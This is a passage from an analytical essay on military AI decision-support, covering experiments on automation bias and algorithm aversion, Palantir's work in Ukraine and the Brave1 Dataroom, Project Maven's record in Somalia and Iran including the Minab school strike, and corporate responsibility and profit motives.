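Payne compared two extremes in the time available for human control. A president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons has some 20 minutes, while a ship relying on automatic defenses against a missile attack has almost none. Most military decisions fall in the "huge swathe of territory in between".

Payne thought technology had driven armed forces into a long retreat from human control. They had first promised a human in the loop, then a human "on the loop", who supervises the system and can intervene while it acts. Payne called the newer phrase, "meaningful human control", "the last trench-line" in that retreat. The phrase could mean approving every strike or only setting the limits for a swarm of drones. Lord Clement-Jones asked for a "ready reckoner" to show where such control was appropriate. Payne was skeptical because a government may change its mind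 once it is losing a war.

A human in the loop can still exercise very little control. Payne warned the committee of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgment without enough critical thought, and saw training as an important defense. Researchers have documented this deference among users of the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems, according to CSET. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

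### What experiments have found about oversight

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the image was clear enough for them to check the advice, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Defense One (2026) reported that cadets were less than half as likely to make that error. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which suggests that they paid attention to evidence of reliability.

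Either training or skill may explain the difference. In the practice round, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, little better than guessing between two answers. People who score that low have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that West Point's training caused the difference.

Israeli military personnel showed more reluctance to rely on targeting software than deference to it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 of them in two experiments using a close replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when expected collateral damage was high. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same work,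 done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but more detailed information removed the gap.

This is good evidence against the assumption that officers will approve whatever the software recommends. It also raises a doubt about Palantir's confidence in interfaces that explain their recommendations, because an explanation that persuades a wary officer to accept a sound recommendation may work equally well for an unsound one. A useful test would therefore check whether explanations help officers distinguish sound recommendations from unsound ones, as well as whether they raise the approval rate.

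Experience with a system could also reduce the caution seen in these experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. Suppose a model wrongly flags 50 vehicles and alert officers catch 40 of the mistakes, so 10 get through. An improved model wrongly flags only 20, but officers who have grown used to its accuracy catch just 5, so 15 get through.

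*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that short decision times and the speed of automated operations turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Neither this argument nor Payne's warning is about a calm first encounter with a machine. The cadets classified ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, so their results are limited evidence of how an officer would review targets for the tenth hour in a row. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* applies the same worry to deliberation, arguing that at machine pace, judgment risks becoming a procedure that people complete without really thinking. This is awkward for Palantir's moral argument, in which the procedure is valuable because someone thinks while following it.

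### More targets within the law

Shereshevsky considers the number of targets AI can generate a deeper risk than automation bias. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back, sometimes because they could not find or strike everything. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If a careful proportionality review took half an hour, one day's output would need 25 hours of an officer's time. The army could add reviewers, but even if they did their work perfectly, the army could lawfully cause far more destruction.

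Volume also affects Dear's comparison of error rates. If people are wrong about 10% of 100 targets a year, they make 10 mistakes. A machine that is wrong about 2% of 50 targets a day makes 365 mistakes a year. Its lower rate would still be an advantage if the army struck the same number of targets, but Dear argues for delegating without saying how many it should strike.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers fully and partly autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Palantir told the House of Lords that international humanitarian law may be a sufficient legal basis even for autonomous weapons, provided that governments turn its principles into practical guidelines, standards and doctrine. It also wanted decision-support systems to prioritize information about possible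 civilian harm. These measures could improve each decision but would not limit how many are made.

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany explore stricter rules. The law could presume a strike illegal if decision-support software assisted it and the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or it could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Lawyers would have to define "high-value", and an enemy might respond by placing more soldiers among civilians to gain protection. Shereshevsky also leaves open whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

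## What Ukraine, Iran and Palantir's commercial interest show about the position

Ukraine and Iran provide some evidence of how Bowman's ideas hold up in war, though none of it comes from Bowman. When Bowman appeared before the House of Lords in April 2023, Palantir had been working in Ukraine for almost a year, but Bowman did not mention that work. No remark by Bowman on that war has surfaced elsewhere. The company's account of the work comes from other executives, chiefly Alex Karp.

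### Palantir's work in Ukraine

Karp met President Volodymyr Zelensky in Kyiv in June 2022 and offered Palantir's software for the country's defense. Bergengruen (2024) reports in *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* that the company supplied it for free and that more than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies came to use it. The software combines satellite images, drone footage, radar and reports from people on the ground, and presents officers with options for striking enemy positions. Civil servants use Palantir's tools to decide which minefields to clear first and to link evidence to alleged Russian war crimes.

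Karp told Bergengruen that the software was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". He has a commercial interest in saying so, and skeptics argue that AI has had little effect on the war of attrition there.

The partnership has since grown. After Karp returned to Kyiv in May 2026, Ukrainian officials credited the partnership with a tool for analyzing air attacks, AI that sifts large volumes of intelligence, and help planning strikes, according to Particle.news' *Ukraine Deepens Palantir Partnership to Train Battlefield AI for Air Defense*. In a Meduza report listed in OECD's *Ukraine Deepens AI Defense Cooperation with Palantir* (2026), Ukraine's defense minister said the technology helps plan strikes deep inside Russia.

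Palantir also told Bergengruen that its models learn and improve with each strike, an impression the company had warned the Lords against in 2023. The two statements can both be true if engineers gather the results of strikes and retrain the model, but each new version then needs to be tested again. Retraining may also train the model on the wrong measure of success, because a drone camera can confirm that a missile hit a building without showing whether the building was a lawful target.

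### The Brave1 Dataroom

In January 2026, Ukraine and Palantir launched the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian companies train and test AI models on battlefield data. The data include visual and thermal images of enemy drones that service members collected, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The first goal is to help interceptor drones autonomously find and destroy Shahed-type attack drones. More than 100 companies had access by June, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

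The number of attacking drones explains the interest in autonomy. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports that Ukraine's commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia could build more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to reach 1,000. Ukraine aims to intercept at least 95%. At that rate, if Russia launched a whole day's production at once, 20 of 400 drones would get through, or 50 of 1,000. Ukraine would have to intercept 98% of the larger wave to let only 20 through.

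The Dataroom comes close to Bowman's idea of "field to learn". Its images cover different weather, times of day and sensors, so developers can find out where a model is brittle before they put it on a drone. Interception is also a relatively safe first use because an attack drone has no crew. Mistakes can still kill people, since a missed drone may reach a city and an interceptor may hit a friendly aircraft. But operators rarely have to weigh a military target against the lives of nearby civilians, so interception resembles the narrow autonomous weapons that Palantir thought might be acceptable.

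Bowman wanted ethicists and policymakers to watch such trials. The ministry's two announcements describe faster development and better accuracy, but give no error rates and mention no outside observers. Other Palantir executives have also stressed speed. Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, told the US Senate in a written statement that Ukraine had cut the time needed to adopt software from years and months to weeks and days. According to Sterling and van den Berg's report for Reuters, Karp told an international summit on responsible military AI that the war had moved the subject on from a "highly erudite ethics discussion" and that success would now depend on choosing the right technology and using it. Karp spoke as if deployment had overtaken the ethical discussion that Bowman wanted it to improve.

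### Consent, data and the end of the war

Ukraine's government invited the technology companies in. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation and now defense minister, told Bergengruen that the aim was to make Ukraine "the world's tech R&D lab". The invitation gives the trials more legitimacy than if a foreign power had imposed them, and Ukrainians benefit from any improvement in their defenses. Still, Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in the UK and Europe, described the early work as a matter of "pure survival". A government in that position may accept risks it would refuse in peacetime. Ukraine's government also cannot consent on behalf of civilians who live near its targets in Russia.

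Thermal images of drones raise few privacy concerns, but Ukraine also holds images of people. Its separate Avengers Labs platform includes pictures of infantry, and Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access in August 2026, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. A British company could therefore train a model on footage of a soldier in a trench without the soldier's knowledge.

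The Dataroom admits only Ukrainian companies that pass a security check. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* notes that public releases do not specify its data rights or commercial terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Palantir may reuse what it learns there, or whether a Ukrainian company may export a model after the war. Keeping the original images in Ukraine would only partly solve the problem, because a company that sells a trained model also sells what the model learned from those images. Rita Konaev of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology raised a related worry with Bergengruen. Most companies in Ukraine say they support US national security goals, but she asked what would happen when they no longer did.

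Ukraine may also want to depend less on Palantir. Its in-house Marichka system is meant to cut battle planning to minutes. In *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack*, Amir (2026) presents it as a challenge to the one layer of Ukraine's military software that Palantir still controls. If Ukraine can move its data and plans from Palantir's software to Marichka, that will be good evidence for the open standards Bowman recommended to the Lords.

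### Maven before Iran

Project Maven has a longer record than Palantir's work in Ukraine. Bowman and Jagasia presented its Pentagon team as a model, but Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven reduced harm after its introduction in Somalia in December 2017.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports figures from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, then 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes account for most of the rise, but strikes were also deadlier on average.

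Maven may not have caused either change. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where earlier rules had required near certainty before a strike. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Little can be inferred about Palantir from the figures, since Google was still working on Maven in 2017. But they are evidence against assuming that adding AI to targeting will by itself spare civilians.

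### Iran and the strike on Minab

The US and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

Armed forces wanted this kind of speed long before Palantir existed. Drone Wars' *The Datafication of War* (2026) traces the idea to the end of the Cold War, when the Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall foresaw networks that would greatly shorten the time between finding a target and destroying it. Palantir's software lets far fewer people work at that pace, as with the team of 20 at the XVIII Airborne Corps.

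If 20 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves and did nothing but review them for a 12-hour shift, they could spend about 14 minutes on each. The public does not know how many people reviewed targets in Iran or when they did so. Staff may have prepared many of the targets before the war, which would have given them longer to check each one, but the information would also have had more time to go out of date.

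One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children, Newsweek reported. According to press accounts citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by November 26, almost nine months after the war began. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). No comment by Bowman on the strike has surfaced.

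Palantir's denial and the reports of outdated intelligence could both be right. Suppose a database still lists a building as a barracks years after it became a school. Software that displays the entry accurately has worked correctly in a narrow sense. But by Palantir's own standard of judging the whole system, investigators should also ask whether the software showed how old the entry was and whether it prompted anyone to look for newer images.

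Maven reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

The safeguards that Bowman and Palantir proposed can be compared with this public record:

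| Safeguard | What the public knows about Minab | What an inquiry could establish |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | Amodei says a human makes the final decision | Who approved the strike and how long they spent on it |
| The interface reveals doubtful data | Officials blame outdated intelligence | Whether the screen showed the age of the information |
| Deliberate delays make users check | Officials blame ignored warnings | Who or what gave the warnings, and whether the software let staff continue |
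| Training prevents automation bias | Officials blame over-reliance on AI | What training staff had and how often they rejected the software's suggestions |
| Records allow later review | The Pentagon has not released its findings | Which records exist and whether anyone outside the Pentagon may read them |

The public cannot fully check any of these safeguards. If the press accounts are right, some of them either failed or were missing, but outsiders cannot tell which. Hudson adds that after grave civilian harm, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit or publicly explain what happened. Without such a rule, even perfect logs would be held by the organization whose conduct is in question.

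### Who answers for a strike

Before the Iran war, Palantir accepted some responsibility for how customers use its products. Asked about generative AI in conflicts, the company cited its ethics policy, which "applies to the full contexts" in which people use the technology. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir response to the use of generative AI in conflict contexts* includes the company's statement that suppliers of technology used in lethal force bear a responsibility.

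In 2026 Palantir emphasized the customer's role more. Mosley said that militaries decide how to use targeting tools. Polly Scully, who leads the company's UK defense work, told Janes in May that a human remains in the loop, but that the system can be "adaptable to the requirement of the military".

These statements are consistent if the military answers for its decisions and the supplier answers for its design. The example of the old barracks entry shows how blame might be divided. If the software hides the date of the entry, the designers share the blame for what follows. If an officer clicks past a clear warning, most of the blame moves to the officer and to whoever set the pace of work. The hardest case is a commander asking Palantir to remove the warning because it slows people down. If Palantir agrees, it can truthfully say that the customer decided, but it also chose to remove the warning.

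Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a supplier refuses certain military uses of its product. Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Mathews (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* that the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" and Anthropic sued. Karp said there was never a sense that the products would be used for domestic surveillance. If so, Anthropic was asking for a guarantee against something the Pentagon did not intend to do, but a written limit would remain when governments or their intentions change.

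The Pentagon's position also has some force. Pirate Wires reports that an update which crippled AI systems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention heightened the administration's fears over who controls the technology. An army cannot rely on a tool that its supplier might alter during a war, and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive as they can a government. Bowman's view that society should not outsource its morality to companies also supports the Pentagon's position. A supplier can respect that view and still decline to sell for certain uses, provided it states its limits before the customer depends on the product.

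Anthropic's limits concerned fully autonomous weapons, and Maven is a decision-support system, so the limits would not have prevented the strike on Minab if a person approved it. Amodei's uncertainty about Claude's role also shows that a supplier may know little about how its model is used inside another company's software on a military network. Palantir is closer to the user and better placed to build in warnings and records, so it has a stronger reason to accept responsibility for them.

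### Mission and profit

The Lords discussed whether companies would restrain the military. The Bishop of Coventry told the witnesses about a Ministry of Defence statement that working with the private sector was a good moral check, because companies would refuse to help if they disapproved. Keith Dear thought the past 300 or 400 years of corporate history gave little reason to expect this, and offered the East India Company as a first example. According to the House of Lords transcript, he argued that even when companies take social concerns seriously, "it is the profit motive still", because their customers care about those concerns.

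Bowman offered a "concrete counterpoint", saying that mission-oriented companies treat responsibility as part of making technology effective and want to work on defense "with the right partners under the right circumstances". Both witnesses, Bowman and Dear, worked for companies that sell technology, although Dear was speaking in a personal capacity.

Palantir's work in Ukraine supports each of them to some extent. The company gave its software away and sent staff into a country at war, which a company interested only in the next quarter's profit would be unlikely to do. But the work also improved its reputation and showed other buyers what it could offer. An investor told Bergengruen that, at a recent European defense conference, nobody would look at a product without "Tested in Ukraine" stamped on it. The Carnegie Endowment similarly writes that Palantir did not develop its platforms to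 fulfill a military tender, and that their business model puts speed, flexibility and returns to investors ahead of national security needs.

The Brennan Center's study of the military AI business describes a market that strongly rewards speed. The Pentagon's budget for 2026 rose by more than 13% to $1 trillion, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the pace of buying new weapons "unacceptably slow". Sankar has blamed excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China. If he means slow purchasing, his complaint is compatible with Palantir's 2023 proposal to regulate brittleness, but a customer in a hurry may not distinguish useful safety tests from needless paperwork.

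Palantir also has some influence over what its customers want. Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) found that the company had hired former staff of the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress, and had sharply increased its spending on lobbying. Defense companies commonly do both, and former officials may understand civilian protection better than software engineers. But if Palantir helps shape the rules for buying AI, a ministry cannot treat them as an independent check on the company.

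A company's sense of mission can also change with its customer's politics. Palantir executives saw Trump's second election victory as a mandate for stricter border control, people familiar with the company told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). That fits Bowman's promise to support democratic institutions whatever their political orientation, but "the right partners" is a weak standard if winning an election is enough to meet it. In 2025, 13 former employees published an open letter criticizing the company's work with the administration, according to Fortune (2026). Palantir has a civil liberties team and an internal ethics hotline, but outsiders cannot see how often either has stopped or changed a project.

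In November 2026, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* described a new focus on civilian protection at the company and linked it to the challenge Palantir expects in a divided Washington. A commercial motive would not make the work worthless. If buyers start to pay for software that spares civilians, Dear's profit motive and Bowman's mission will lead to the same product. The two conflict when a safeguard loses Palantir a sale. This could happen if Palantir insisted that independent investigators be able to read Maven's records after a strike like the one on Minab, and the Pentagon refused.
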